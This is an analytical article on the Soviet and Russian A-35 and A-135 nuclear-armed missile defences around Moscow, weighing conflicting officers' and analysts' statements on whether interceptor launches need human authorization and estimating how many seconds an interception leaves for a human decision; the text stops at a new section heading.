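# Automatic engagement and human authorization in Moscow's nuclear-armed missile defences, the A-35 and A-135

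## The two Moscow missile defences and the meanings of "automatic"

The A-35 and the A-135 are missile defence systems that the Soviet Union built around Moscow to destroy incoming nuclear warheads in flight with nuclear-armed interceptor missiles. The A-35 entered service around the early 1970s. The A-135 replaced it, went on duty in 1995 and still guards the city. Some Russian officers and commentators have called the A-135 fully automatic, and one of them has said this includes the authorization to launch. Others have said that a person must press a button. Part of the disagreement comes from the word "automatic", since one step in an interception can be automatic while the next is not.

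### Why the interceptors are nuclear

A ballistic missile fires its engines only for the first few minutes of flight. After that its warhead coasts, mostly through space, and comes down on the target at several kilometres per second. The defender has to find the warhead on radar, predict its path and bring an interceptor close enough to destroy it. The attacker can make this harder by releasing decoys, which are light objects that look like warheads on radar, or by putting several warheads on one missile. Engineers use the term "discrimination" for telling real warheads from decoys and debris.

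The first successful Soviet interceptor carried a conventional charge. It belonged to System A, an experimental defence at the Sary Shagan test range in Kazakhstan, which brought down a ballistic missile warhead in March 1961. O'Connor (2009), in *Russian/Soviet Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, describes the charge as TNT packed with 16,000 tungsten-carbide balls. A command from the ground detonated it, producing a disc of fragments. The guidance had to be very accurate because the fragments had to hit the target.

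The authorities had decreed a nuclear charge for the A-35 by 1964. The first plans called for a low yield, but the designers ended up with about one megaton, though the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002) puts the yield at several megatons. O'Connor links the larger yield to accuracy, because a bigger burst still destroys the target when the interceptor misses by more. RBC-Ukraine's *Moscow still relies on Soviet-era missile* gives the same explanation for the A-135. Both are outsiders' accounts of the designers' reasoning, though the physics is simple.

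The analyst Pavel Podvig remarks in *Very modest expectations* (2012), a post on his website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, that a nuclear burst would also be useful where several warheads arrive together in one cloud of decoys. He found Russian designers and officers extremely sceptical that anyone could build a reliable defence without nuclear charges.

The Union of Concerned Scientists lists the A-35's own nuclear-armed interceptors among the things that could have blinded its radars, and the Russian analyst Vladimir Frolov made a similar point about the present system in Defense News' *Russia releases video of its modernized ballistic missile defense system* (2018). It is unclear how severe this effect would be. Soviet testers exposed System A to five high-altitude nuclear explosions, and according to O'Connor it kept working. The interceptors could also endanger people below. *A-135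 / ABM-3*, a reference page on the GlobalSecurity website, cites expert warnings that a single interceptor charge could contaminate 77 square miles. A mistaken launch could cause a nuclear explosion near Moscow, so it matters who or what decides to fire.

### From System A to the present force

Construction of the A-35 began around Moscow in 1962. The plan was for eight launch complexes with 16 interceptors each, but builders finished only four. The CIA's *Moscow ABM System and Related RDT&E and Missile Early Warning Facilities* ("ABM" stands for anti-ballistic missile), a secret 1983 report since partly released, gives the most detailed outside inventory, based on American satellite photographs. The A-35 had 64 long-range A-350 interceptors, which NATO named Galosh, to hit warheads above the atmosphere. Radars at each complex tracked the target and steered the interceptor, while two much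 larger radars, Dog House and later Cat House, watched for attacks and helped manage the battle. Crews assembled and fuelled the missiles at a support base in Borovsk, south-west of the city. Computers at a command and computing post processed the radar data and controlled the interceptors.

Sources disagree about when the A-35 entered service. CIA analysts judged that it probably first became operational in the late 1960s and reached full capability in the early 1970s. O'Connor gives 1971 for a preliminary status, and other accounts give 1972. The dates differ partly because the Soviets usually put a system on trial duty before accepting it. The first stage of the A-35 began trial duty in September 1971. An upgraded version meant to cope with jammers and decoys, the A-35M, took over in 1978 according to O'Connor, or in 1979 according to a 1985 Soviet memo that Podvig published.

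By then the ABM Treaty of 1972 limited what either superpower could build. It allowed the Soviet Union and the United States two defended areas each, with up to 100 launchers and 100 interceptors per area (Article III, University of Minnesota Human Rights Library text). A protocol of 1974 cut the two areas to one. The Soviet Union gave up the right to defend a field of intercontinental missiles and the United States the right to defend its capital, although each could later switch to the other kind of area (United Nations text). These limits applied to Moscow's defence until June 2002, when the United States withdrew from the treaty, according to NTI. Russia has kept a missile defence only around Moscow.

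Work on the A-135 began in 1971 according to www1.ru (2025), a Russian news site, or in 1968 according to O'Connor. The system is built around the Don-2N, a four-sided radar at Sofrino, north of Moscow, that tracks targets in every direction and guides the interceptors. The command post is also at Sofrino. Early-warning radars on the edges of the country send the system their first detections. The designers gave it two kinds of interceptor, both in underground silos. The long-range 51T6 was to strike targets above the atmosphere, and the very fast, short-range 53T6 was to intercept whatever got through after it entered the atmosphere. Waiting until then leaves less time but helps to distinguish warheads from decoys, because air slows the lighter decoys more.

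The Ministry of Defence refused to accept the A-135 after trials at Sary Shagan in 1987 and sent it back to industry, Podvig writes. A second series of trials followed in 1989, and in 1990 the system entered a pilot phase in which industry representatives operated it alongside soldiers. It went on combat duty in 1995, though sources differ on when it entered service. According to www1.ru, the state adopted the system on 17 February 1995. *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations*, an enthusiast's detailed chronology, dates formal combat alert to 1 December 1995 and acceptance to 1996. O'Connor calls the system operational as early as 1989.

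Soviet officials did not expect either system to stop a large attack. In the 1985 memo, they said the A-35M could stop "a single ballistic missile from some directions", or up to six shorter-range missiles of the American Pershing 2 type. They expected the A-135 to stop one or two intercontinental missiles, or up to 35 Pershings. Podvig takes "missile" here to mean roughly one warhead with its decoys. These figures matter for human control because approving shots at one warhead is a very different task for an officer from approving shots at 35.

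Sources disagree most about the number of long-range interceptors. Podvig (2017), in *Missile defense in Russia*, lists 16. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Early warning*, the status page on Podvig's own site, gives 32, and the GlobalSecurity page gives 32 to 36. The larger figure probably comes from planning documents. In Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Moscow ABM interceptor sites* (2005), Podvig traced it to a 1974 draft with four groups of eight missiles. Those 32 long-range interceptors, plus 68 short-range ones, would have made up the 100 that the treaty allowed. Observations of the sites fit 16 better. The CIA's photo-interpreters found eight new silos at each of two old A-35 complexes and none at the other two, and O'Connor later identified the same two eight-silo sites. The long-range missiles left service in 2002 or 2003 according to GlobalSecurity, and by about 2006 according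 to Podvig.

The short-range force is better documented. The status page, updated in 2026, lists 68 53T6 interceptors at five sites close to the city: 16 each at Lytkarino and Skhodnya, and 12 each at Sofrino, Korolev and Vnukovo. The 9th Missile Defence Division operates them from its headquarters at Sofrino, according to Defence24's *Anti-aircraft fog of war around Moscow*. Russia has been testing a replacement for years. *#PutinAtWar* (2018), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, covers two launches, and the latest interceptor test in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Blog archive* dates from December 2022. O'Connor believes conventional explosives have presumably replaced the nuclear charges in the 53T6. Podvig doubts it, because conventional interception would probably require redesigning the whole system, including the radar and software.

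### The engagement cycle and five places for a person

The engagement cycle is a fixed sequence of detection, tracking, discrimination, interceptor assignment, launch, guidance and detonation. In the A-135, according to O'Connor, an early-warning radar detects the target and sends its track to a command centre, which forwards it to the Don-2N radar. The Don-2N then tracks the target and sends its measurements to the command post, where computers process them before they go to the launch sites. Because the interceptor cannot guide itself, the radar tracks both it and the target after launch, and radio commands from the ground steer it to the meeting point. When the system still had both kinds of missile, the 51T6 would have fired first and the 53T6 would have engaged any targets that survived. Only the 53T6 remains, so the system can now intercept targets only at the later stage.

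A person could give or withhold permission at five points, two of which can come long before any attack.

1. Mating the warhead. To mate an interceptor is to fit the nuclear charge to the missile. Until someone has done so, no error in the computers can produce a nuclear explosion, whatever they launch. Crews of the A-35M, by O'Connor's account, kept one version of the interceptor at a support facility, left dummies on the launchers, and armed and fuelled the real missiles before they took them out. For the A-135 there are reports that the warheads normally sit in storage, apart from the missiles.

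2. Ordering combat mode. Combat mode is the state in which the system may carry out an engagement, as opposed to its routine duty of watching the sky. The change is a physical event as well as an order: according to *Soviet A-135 ABM System Locations*, sirens warn people outdoors to take shelter and the radar complex goes over to its own generators. The order applies to the whole system and to no target in particular.

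3. Enabling fire. Here a person permits the system to shoot at whatever it then classifies as a target, without choosing the individual shots. In some designs this might be the same act as ordering combat mode. In others the system could track targets and compute solutions in combat mode while a separate switch still blocked the launches.

4. Approving each shot. Under shot-by-shot authorization the computers propose a target or an interceptor, and nothing leaves the silo until a person agrees. The quality of that agreement depends on how long the person has and what the screen shows.

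5. Aborting after launch. An interceptor that depends on radio commands offers a last chance, at least on paper. In System A the order to detonate also came from the ground, so an operator with the right control could have withheld it. Whether the crews of the later systems had such a control, and enough seconds to use it, is a separate matter.

The ability to act at one of these points differs from the right to do so. Nuclear release authority is the right to order or permit the use of a nuclear weapon, and in most states it belongs to the political leadership. A leader may predelegate it, which means giving commanders this authority in advance, under stated conditions. A duty officer who enables fire with nuclear interceptors in the silos must either be given release authority at the time or already hold it through predelegation. Without either, the switch may still work, but using it would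 be unauthorized.

### Automated, automatic and the loop

Suppose that in a crisis Moscow orders the warheads out of storage and crews fit them to the missiles. The duty commander at Sofrino switches the system to combat mode and enables fire. Half an hour later the radar picks up an object, and the computers classify it as a warhead, select an interceptor, launch it, steer it and detonate it while the commander watches. An engineer who wrote the software could honestly call this system fully automatic, because the computers carried out the whole engagement. The commander could also honestly say that it never fires without a human decision, because people first had to have the warheads fitted, switch the system to combat mode and enable fire.

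Russian has two words that help distinguish such statements, provided that speakers and translators use them carefully. In an *avtomatizirovannyi* (automated) system, the computer may find the target and recommend a shot, but a person has to carry out the decision. An *avtomaticheskii* (automatic) system acts by itself once it is running. The two adjectives look and sound alike, and translating both as "automatic" loses the distinction. Either word can also describe only part of a system. Interceptors need automatic guidance because nobody can steer them by hand at several kilometres per second, but a system with automatic guidance may still have an automated launch.

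English-language writing on autonomous weapons makes a similar distinction. A human is "in the loop" if the machine cannot fire until that person approves the particular engagement, which corresponds to the fourth point. A human is "on the loop" if the machine acts by itself while someone supervises and can stop it, either by aborting after launch or by withdrawing permission to fire. The commander at Sofrino in the example is on the loop if there is a way to intervene and outside the loop if there is none. Neither term covers mating or the order for combat mode well, because both can happen hours or days before there is any target to approve, but these early acts could still be the most important human control over a nuclear interceptor.

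So calling the A-135 automatic, or saying that a person must press a button, explains little unless it is clear which step the speaker meant. For both the A-35 and the A-135, we need to know which of the five steps involved a person.

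## What Russian officers and analysts have said about launch authorization

Mikhail Khodarenok, a retired colonel who comments on military affairs in the Russian press, has made the broadest public claim about the A-135's autonomy. In March 2017 he told the state news outlet Sputnik that the system was "completely autonomous" in finding the target, locking on to it, authorizing the interceptor's launch and aiming it. His remarks appeared in *Always on Guard* (2017), an article for the fiftieth anniversary of the Soviet missile defence troops. Two commanders of missile defence forces, Colonel Andrei Cheburin and Major General Sergei Grabchuk, have also stressed the system's speed or its automatic operation, but neither mentioned who authorizes a launch in the remarks that reached English-language outlets. The analyst Oleg Shakirov, by contrast, reportedly wrote in 2023 that people still have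 to press the button.

### The claims for automatic operation

Khodarenok's list covers most of the engagement cycle, but it starts only once the system is looking for targets. Sputnik describes the earlier steps in its own words. It says that once the early-warning network has detected a missile, Russia's leaders have time to decide on a counterstrike, and "at the same time, the combat mode is activated on the A-135." Sputnik does not say who or what activates it. It could be an officer at Sofrino, the General Staff, or an automatic signal from the early-warning network. Even if Khodarenok is right about everything that happens in combat mode, a person might still have to order the system into it.

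"Authorization" is also ambiguous. In its ordinary sense, it would mean that the computers give the permission an officer would otherwise give, leaving nobody at the fourth of the five points, the approval of each shot. But engineers also use the word for a technical signal. In Russian fighter aircraft, for instance, a "launch permitted" symbol appears on the pilot's display when the computer calculates that the target is within range, and the pilot still has to pull the trigger. Khodarenok may have meant only that the A-135's computers issue a similar signal when an interceptor can reach its target.

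The word "autonomous" can also mislead, because Russian writers often use it for equipment that can operate without outside support. Military Review's *Our rocket, one might say, will hit a fly in space*, a photo report from inside the Don-2N radar, says the station can fight in "an autonomous mode" because it has its own power and water supplies, refrigeration equipment, repair units and food. Space Daily's *Moscow's Air Defense Registered a Dozen Missile Launches in 2016* uses the word for the radar's ability to keep working after it loses a connection. Neither passage is about machines making decisions instead of people.

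If Khodarenok used the word in this sense, he meant that the A-135 does everything with its own equipment and crew, so the authorization could come from an officer at the command post. But the other items on his list are all tasks for computers, and he did not suggest that authorization was an exception. The literal reading is the most natural, though only his original Russian wording could settle the question.

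Cheburin commanded the missile defence division that operates the system when he spoke to the radio station Echo of Moscow on 23 January 2016. According to Sputnik's *Super Brain*, he said that the system needs a fraction of a second to determine the type of an incoming warhead and pick the interceptor to destroy it. He added that "the whole system works in automatic mode", since people's brains are too slow to work this out in time.

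In Cheburin's account, the brain is too slow to classify the warhead and choose the interceptor, which are the discrimination and assignment steps of the engagement cycle. An officer who could never compute which of 68 interceptors has the best chance might still have time to press a button approving the computer's choice. When Cheburin said "the whole system", he may have meant the launch as well, but he named only those two tasks.

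Eight weeks earlier, in an interview on 30 November 2015 reported in Sputnik's *Impenetrable Shield*, Cheburin had called Moscow's missile defence "a complex automated network". If the translators were careful, he switched from *avtomatizirovannyi* (automated) in that interview to *avtomaticheskii* (automatic) in the later one. The change may mean little, because "automated" is the stock Russian term for any computerized military command system, and Cheburin was describing the network as a whole in the first interview and the moment of interception in the second.

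In an interview with the Defence Ministry newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda*, reported in English by the military news site DefenceTalk, Grabchuk said that combat operations take several dozen minutes but that the battle itself "can last less than a minute". During the longer period, the system selects targets at ranges of several thousand kilometres and keeps refining its identification of warheads. DefenceTalk opens its article with only the shorter figure, so a reader who stopped there would think the whole defence lasts less than a minute.

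The longer period could leave time for somebody to order combat mode and enable fire, even if the last minute is too short for approving each shot. Grabchuk did not say whether anybody takes either step. He said the early-warning network passes target data to the missile defence system, "which begins its combat cycle". Taken literally, this means one machine starts another, but generals often leave out the crew when they describe equipment, so the sentence is weak evidence that no officer is involved.

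### The claims for a human decision

Shakirov's *Russian thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) surveys what Russians have written about artificial intelligence and nuclear weapons. The European Leadership Network, a think tank, published it as one of four such surveys it commissioned on different nuclear powers. According to study notes of the same title on Knowt, a website for students, the Don-2N can track more than 100 complex ballistic targets automatically, but human operators must still "press the button" to launch interceptors.

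The notes give no source for this. Shakirov took his material on early warning and command mainly from Russian military journals, and added relevant remarks by serving officers and officials. The reference to a button may therefore come from someone who knew the system well, or from a journalist's turn of phrase. Shakirov is well placed to judge Russian sources. According to his European Leadership Network author page, *Oleg Shakirov*, he worked at several Moscow think tanks and at the Russian Diplomatic Academy before he became a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins University. Nothing in that career suggests first-hand knowledge of the A-135's firing procedures, so the reliability of his statement depends on its source.

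Sputnik's account later changed. *Which Russian Weapons Systems Have Built-In AI?* (2023) says that the Don-2N detects targets automatically and "offers a course of action for operators", and that interceptors follow "if an intercept decision is made". This phrase, too, leaves out who decides. But offering operators a course of action would have little point unless they could accept or refuse it, so the article implies that a human chooses after the targets have appeared.

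Nikolai Poroskov had written something very similar in 2022 in *Zvezda*, a weekly that belongs to the Defence Ministry's media group. According to an English summary, his article says that the radar detects nuclear warheads automatically, sends the information to the interceptor launchers and offers options for action. The wording is so close that Sputnik may have borrowed it, so the two articles can't be counted as independent sources. Sputnik also wrongly says that the interceptors themselves find targets and tell warheads from decoys, which is done by the radar and computers on the ground. A writer who made that mistake may not have known much about the firing procedure.

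The same Sputnik article shows how loosely the Russian press uses "automatic". It reports that the S-350 Vityaz, a newer anti-aircraft missile system with conventional warheads, shot down Ukrainian aircraft and drones in "fully automatic mode". A few lines later it says that the operators "retain the last word" and can approve the computer's plan or enter another. The Vityaz may have two modes, one with human approval and one without, or "fully automatic" may have meant only that the computer prepared everything for the operator's consent. If Cheburin and Khodarenok used the word as loosely, their statements would not rule out human authorization of a launch.

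Russian officers have been more explicit about early warning, the stage before the A-135 becomes involved. Sergey Suchkov, who headed Russia's main centre for missile attack warning, said radars and command posts automatically detected a North Korean launch in March 2022. But, as Shakirov's paper quotes the account, "the final decision on the validity of the launch was made by the personnel" after they had analysed the missile's parameters. Knowt also reports that Yury Anoshko, who heads the company Radio Technical and Information Systems, insisted that people must make the decisions based on early-warning data because a software error could have irreversible consequences. He cited the film *Terminator* as a warning.

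These statements matter for the A-135 because its engagement normally begins with early-warning data. If officers must first confirm that an attack is real, the interceptors do nothing until a person has made that judgement. But Suchkov was describing a foreign missile test in peacetime, when his staff could take their time and no one was preparing to fire. He did not say that the A-135 waits for his centre to confirm an attack. Cheburin's remarks suggest that it may not have to, since he said that the Don-2N can search for a warhead without outside targeting information. Anoshko was saying how decisions should be made, which is weaker evidence of how officers at Sofrino make them.

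### Karakayev's two words

Colonel General Sergey Karakayev commands the Strategic Missile Forces, which operate Russia's land-based intercontinental missiles. He has distinguished "automated" from "automatic" more sharply than anyone who spoke about Moscow's defences. According to Knowt, he said that the system for delivering combat orders to his forces is automated but not automatic, so it needs human input. He also rejected the idea that progress in artificial intelligence would make duty officers unnecessary. Igor Fazletdinov, a Russian military scholar, has argued that people should keep a role in controlling nuclear complexes however advanced artificial intelligence becomes. Knowt describes a strong consensus on this among Russian military writers.

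Karakayev's statement may not apply to the A-135, although that system also fires nuclear weapons. The A-135 belongs to the Aerospace Forces, a separate service for which Karakayev was not speaking. Its task is also different. An order to launch intercontinental missiles begins or answers a nuclear war, and a government has strong reasons to keep that decision for its leaders even if it takes some minutes longer. An interceptor's target is already falling on Moscow, so a late decision to fire is useless.

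Karakayev's remark shows that a senior Russian officer can choose deliberately between the two words and expect his audience to notice. This makes it a little harder to dismiss Cheburin's "automatic mode" as careless speech. Cheburin was also a professional soldier, and he gave a reason for his choice of word.

Russian accounts differ even on launch authorization for the intercontinental missiles. Perimeter, which Western writers call "Dead Hand", is a Soviet-built system meant to ensure retaliation if an attack kills the leadership. A popular article in Sputnik says that it can decide to retaliate when the General Staff does not respond. According to Knowt, the Russian analyst Dmitry Stefanovich says that a fully automatic retaliatory strike is technically feasible but that people currently keep control.

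### Whether the accounts contradict each other

The table sets the statements about Moscow's defences against the five points at which a person could give or withhold permission.

| Point | Statements that suggest no person | Statements that suggest a person |
|---|---|---|
| Mating the warhead | None | None |
| Ordering combat mode | Grabchuk, who mentions nobody; Sputnik in 2017 is equally vague | Suchkov, if his staff must confirm an attack first |
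| Enabling fire | None | Shakirov, if one press of the button permits all launches |
| Approving each shot | Khodarenok; possibly Cheburin | Shakirov, if every launch needs a press; Poroskov and Sputnik in 2023, if operators choose among options |
| Aborting after launch | None | None |

Khodarenok and Shakirov contradict each other only if they were describing the same step in the launch process. If the button enables the system to fire, as in the earlier example of the commander at Sofrino, Shakirov would be right that no missile launches until a person presses it, Khodarenok would be right that the system authorizes its own launches, and Cheburin and Grabchuk would be right as well.

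Poroskov's options for action fit less well with enabling fire in advance, because an officer would have no options to consider before there were targets. His description suggests that the computers first show the crew the incoming targets and a proposed response. The crew might then approve the plan for the entire attack with one decision, which "press the button" could also describe. This decision would come later than enabling fire in advance, but it would take far less time than approving 20 or 30 launches one by one.

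The A-135 might also have several modes, as the Vityaz seems to, with the commander choosing between them according to the size of the attack. Officers could then confirm the launch against a single missile but let the system launch automatically against many. None of the speakers mentions such a choice, but it would explain why knowledgeable people describe the same system so differently.

The accounts can be reconciled, but that is not strong evidence that any of these arrangements exists, because vague statements are easy to reconcile. Khodarenok may have been wrong about authorization, or the notes on Shakirov's paper may have shortened a more careful sentence. The statements do agree that the system detects and tracks its targets automatically. Cheburin adds that it identifies warheads and chooses interceptors by itself, and none of the other sources contradicts him. The evidence about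 permission to launch consists of one sentence from a commentator, a conflicting sentence in a set of student notes, and the hints in Poroskov and Sputnik.

### Knowledge, secrecy and motive

Cheburin and Grabchuk almost certainly knew whether a person must authorize a launch, but they were also the least free to say, since the procedure for firing a nuclear interceptor would be among the most closely guarded facts about their command. When Military Review photographed the command post inside the Don-2N, the staff had switched off all the monitors in the first hall because everything at the station is secret. The officers' silence about human authorization is therefore weak evidence that none is required, since they may not have been allowed to discuss it.

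The presence of a crew also doesn't show whether a person must authorize a launch. Military Review reports that a combat crew works at the radar around the clock, and Space Daily quotes the military's press service as saying that more than 200 radar operators take up their stations every day. But the crew duties that Military Review lists are analysing the situation in space and controlling the station's equipment, and a radar needs people for those whether or not they have any say over the interceptors.

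Khodarenok could speak more freely, but Sputnik introduces him only as a military expert, and he did not explain how he knew. He also said in the interview that no missile defence gives complete protection against a massive nuclear strike, that such systems can intercept only a limited number of warheads and that an enemy could find out the coordinates of their silos. Since he admitted these weaknesses, he was probably not trying to exaggerate the system's capabilities, though he may have simplified for a general audience.

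In Sputnik's report of November 2015, Cheburin called Moscow's defence the only system in the world able to intercept any kind of ballistic missile from any direction. Soviet officials had been far more modest in the 1985 memo. Commanders have an interest in making their weapons sound formidable, and describing the defence as automatic helps them do so. Attackers would then expect it to respond without delay, even if they killed or confused the people in charge.

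The speakers who stress human control also had an interest in doing so. Karakayev and Anoshko were talking about artificial intelligence when many people feared that a computer might start a nuclear war, and it suited them to promise that officers would stay in charge. The dates fit this explanation, since the statements that stress automatic operation come from 2016 and 2017, and those that mention operators come from 2022 and 2023. The procedure could have changed in between, as Khodarenok said that the military had modernized the A-135 several times. But he described those upgrades as mainly new computers that made the system faster, which would be an odd reason to give people a larger role. More likely, the writers' interests had changed. Someone writing about missile defence in 2017 could present a system that works without people as an achievement, while someone writing about military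 artificial intelligence in 2023 had to address who was in control.

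## How much time an interception leaves for a human decision

Cheburin's remark that people's brains are too slow for missile defence can be checked by calculating the time available, which doesn't depend on what an officer was free to say. Cheburin was largely right about approving individual shots by the short-range interceptors, because an officer would have about 16 seconds for a single warhead, and often less. But someone could give the system permission to fire many minutes earlier.

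The time left for a person is whatever the machines do not use:

decision margin = time from detection to interception − interceptor flight time − time for tracking and discrimination

A longer-range radar detects the warhead earlier. But if the computers still cannot distinguish it from its decoys, the extra time is spent waiting for them to do so, and the officer has no more time to decide.

### The last half-minute

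The example here is a warhead from an American intercontinental missile, arriving at 7 km/s and descending at 23 degrees to the horizontal. According to DefenceTalk, Grabchuk gave 7 km/s as the top speed of such targets. The angle is also realistic, because a warhead comes down at roughly the angle at which it went up. Baylor (2016) calculated in *A Simulation of Minuteman Trajectories* that an early Minuteman on its longest flight released its warhead at 6.9 km/s and 24.2 degrees.

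If the Don-2N first detects this warhead 3,700 km away, which is a generous figure, the warhead is about 530 seconds from Moscow at a constant 7 km/s. The true time would be somewhat longer, since a warhead moves more slowly near the top of its path.

Most of those nine minutes may not help in choosing a target, because light decoys keep pace with the warhead in space. This section assumes that the computers can tell them apart from it only below 100 km, which *Hypersonic Weapons* (Wright and Tracy, 2023) gives as the usual upper edge of the atmosphere, and that the interceptor meets the warhead at 30 km. The military news site Air Recognition reports that an upgraded 53T6 can reach targets above 50 km, 1.5 times as high as the older version, which would put the older limit a little above 30 km.

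Descending at 23 degrees, the warhead travels about 180 km between altitudes of 100 and 30 km (70 km divided by the sine of 23 degrees), which takes 26 seconds. This ignores drag, but a heavy warhead loses little speed that high up. The interceptor flies at 3 km/s, according to Air Recognition, so it needs about 10 seconds to climb 30 km, or slightly more including acceleration.

In this calculation, the interception comes 519 seconds after detection. The first 493 seconds pass before the air begins to separate the decoys from the warheads, and the interceptor's flight takes the last 10. That leaves 16 seconds for the computers to finish telling them apart, assign an interceptor and launch it, and for anything a person has to do.

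If the computers need only a fraction of a second to classify the warhead and choose the interceptor, as Cheburin said, the officer has nearly all of the 16 seconds left. That is enough time to press a button once for one warhead, but hardly enough to check the computers' work by asking another radar station or questioning the classification. The officer would mostly be trusting the information on the screen.

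The 16-second deadline is also somewhat flexible, because a late interceptor can still meet the warhead lower down. On the same assumptions, a five-second delay would lower the meeting point from 30 km to about 23 km, and a ten-second delay would lower it to about 16 km. Khodarenok, in a chapter for a 2013 book on missile defence from the think tank Carnegie, put the best height for an attacker's warhead to explode over a city at 5 to 10 km. The defenders could therefore delay for some seconds and still intercept the warhead above that height, but their own nuclear charge would explode closer to the ground.

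### Changing the assumptions

The 16 seconds depend on several guesses. The table changes one feature of the example at a time, with all times in seconds.

| Case | Warhead's descent to interception, once sorting is possible | Interceptor flight | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 26 | 10 | 16 |
| Decoys separate only below 80 km | 18 | 10 | 8 |
| Interceptor must fly 60 km to the meeting point | 26 | 20 | 6 |
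| Upgraded interceptor, 4 km/s, meeting the warhead at 50 km | 18 | 12.5 | 6 |
| Steep descent, 40 degrees | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Shallow descent, 10 degrees | 58 | 10 | 48 |

Detection range does not appear in the table because it has no effect on this last stage. Air Recognition gives the A-135 a maximum detection range of 1,200 to 1,500 km for ballistic targets, far below the "several thousand kilometres" that Grabchuk mentioned. A warhead detected at 1,500 km would be about 214 seconds away instead of 530, but the officer would still have 16 seconds after the decoys fell behind.

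The upgraded interceptor can reach warheads at a higher altitude, but using that ability leaves the crew less time to decide, because the interception comes sooner after the atmosphere begins to separate warheads from decoys. If the crew still aimed to intercept at 30 km, the interceptor's higher speed would give them two or three more seconds.

The two angles in the table come from Baylor's simulation of a later Minuteman on a flight of about 8,500 km. A high path takes almost 45 minutes and ends at an angle of 40 degrees, while a low path takes 24 minutes and ends at 10 degrees. The low path shortens the attack as a whole but lengthens its last stage, because the warhead crosses the atmosphere at a shallower angle.

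Submarines can shorten the flight much further. In *Depressed Trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) modelled the American Trident II, a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM), on low, fast "depressed" trajectories. They calculated that it could cover 1,850 km in about 7 minutes instead of the normal 12.5, and 3,000 km in roughly 9 or 10. Parts of the Barents Sea, off Russia's northern coast, are within 1,850 km of Moscow. A warhead on such a trajectory would come in at a shallow angle of 5 to 10 degrees, so the crew might have most of a minute to approve a shot but only a few minutes to realize that an attack had begun.

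An attack with many warheads makes individual approval much harder. In the Carnegie chapter, Khodarenok describes the cloud of objects around an attacking missile's warheads as about 300 km long and 100 km across. It would typically hold about ten warheads and heavy decoys, a few dozen light decoys and hundreds of thousands of strips of radar-reflecting chaff. The heavy decoys stay with the warheads even in the atmosphere, so a crew might have ten plausible targets instead of one. At 7 km/s the cloud takes 43 seconds to pass a given point, so new targets would appear before the crew had finished with the first ones.

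The 35 Pershing 2 missiles in the Soviet memo would arrive more slowly than an intercontinental warhead, at perhaps 4 km/s, but more steeply, at around 40 degrees. On the same assumptions, this leaves about 17 seconds to decide. If all 35 arrived together, an officer approving each shot separately would have half a second for each. The officer could still approve the whole group with one press, but would be approving the computers' plan without examining the targets.

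The most important assumption is that only the atmosphere can separate warheads from decoys. In the basic example, an officer would have about two minutes to approve a shot if the Don-2N could reliably identify the warhead at 1,000 km. Grabchuk's account suggests that the system may not always have to wait for the atmosphere to separate them. But the inability to tell warheads from decoys reliably held back the Soviet programme. According to Podvig's chapter in the Carnegie book, a review commission set up in 1967 found that none of the designs it reviewed could distinguish targets from decoys.

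### The slower clock of the A-35

The A-35 intercepted above the atmosphere, so it could not use the air to tell warheads from decoys, and its interceptors had much farther to fly. Published figures give the A-350 interceptor a range of 320 to 350 km and a top speed of Mach 4, or about 1.3 km/s, and the Dog House and Cat House radars a range of about 2,800 km.

Suppose one of these radars detects a warhead at its full range and the interceptor meets it 350 km from Moscow. The warhead covers the 2,450 km between those points in 350 seconds. The interceptor needs about 270 seconds to reach the meeting point, which leaves about 80 seconds for tracking, discrimination and any human decision.

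This estimate of the margin is probably too low, because the published interceptor speed looks low. A missile would need a speed of nearly 2 km/s to coast to a distance of 350 km. At an average of 2 km/s, the flight takes 175 seconds and the margin rises to almost three minutes. The crew could also let the warhead come closer. If the interceptor flew at the slower published speed and met the warhead 200 km away, about 217 seconds would remain.

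Early-warning radars could have added to this time. The station at Olenegorsk, in the far north-west of Russia, is about 1,400 km from Moscow. For a warhead coming from that direction, a radar there with the same range would have gained up to 200 seconds. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) says that the first stations, at Olenegorsk and at Skrunda in Latvia, were probably built mainly to warn the Moscow missile defence. They supplied it with data, but the two systems had serious compatibility problems.

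The A-35 was also designed for few targets. It had eight groups of eight interceptors, and each group was meant to stop one missile. A crew could therefore have approved its shots one at a time, at least against the small attacks it was built for. But the crew would not have learned much more by waiting longer, because the radars still could not identify decoys.

### One decision, minutes earlier

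An officer who enables the system in advance does not have to wait for the decoys to fall behind. The officer needs only a credible report that missiles are on their way, which can arrive soon after launch because, according to Grabchuk, satellites record the launch.

In Baylor's simulation, a Minuteman warhead on its longest flight begins to re-enter the atmosphere just over 35 minutes after launch. If the warning takes two minutes to reach the missile defence command post, more than half an hour remains to order combat mode and enable fire. According to Podvig, an ordinary submarine missile aimed at Moscow takes 17 to 22 minutes, which leaves roughly 15 to 20 minutes. A Trident on the 7-minute trajectory would leave about three and a half minutes before its warhead was low enough for the computers to begin sorting it.

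Even that is enough time for an officer who already has the authority to act, but it may not be enough to find a political leader, explain the situation and get an answer. American crews faced similar limits with their own nuclear-armed interceptors.

With these timings, the A-135 had to classify dozens of objects, match interceptors to them and time the launches automatically, because nobody could do this by hand in the last half-minute. That half-minute would look the same whether an officer had enabled the system ten minutes before or a signal from the early-warning network had done so. The system's speed is therefore not evidence of who enabled it, or of whether any person did, and it can't be used to establish whether Khodarenok's or Shakirov's account is correct.

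Khodarenok's chapter, from four years before his remarks to Sputnik, also separates the two stages. He wrote that missile defence operates only automatically "once placed into its combat cycle" and that the national leadership cannot intervene after that. He was describing missile defences in general, to explain why Russia and NATO could not easily run one together. He did not say who places the system into the cycle.

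He went further and described wartime operation with "all switches and levers blocked" so that the crew could not interfere. The shortage of time is a reason not to wait for an officer's approval, but it does not require blocking a stop button, which causes no delay because the machine carries on unless someone presses it. In the basic example, an officer watching the screen would have 16 seconds to cancel the launch and perhaps another 10 to abort the interceptor in flight, if the controls allowed it. Designers would have needed another reason to lock those controls, such as a fear that a frightened crew would stop the defence by mistake.

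### If the Moscow radar is the first to see the attack

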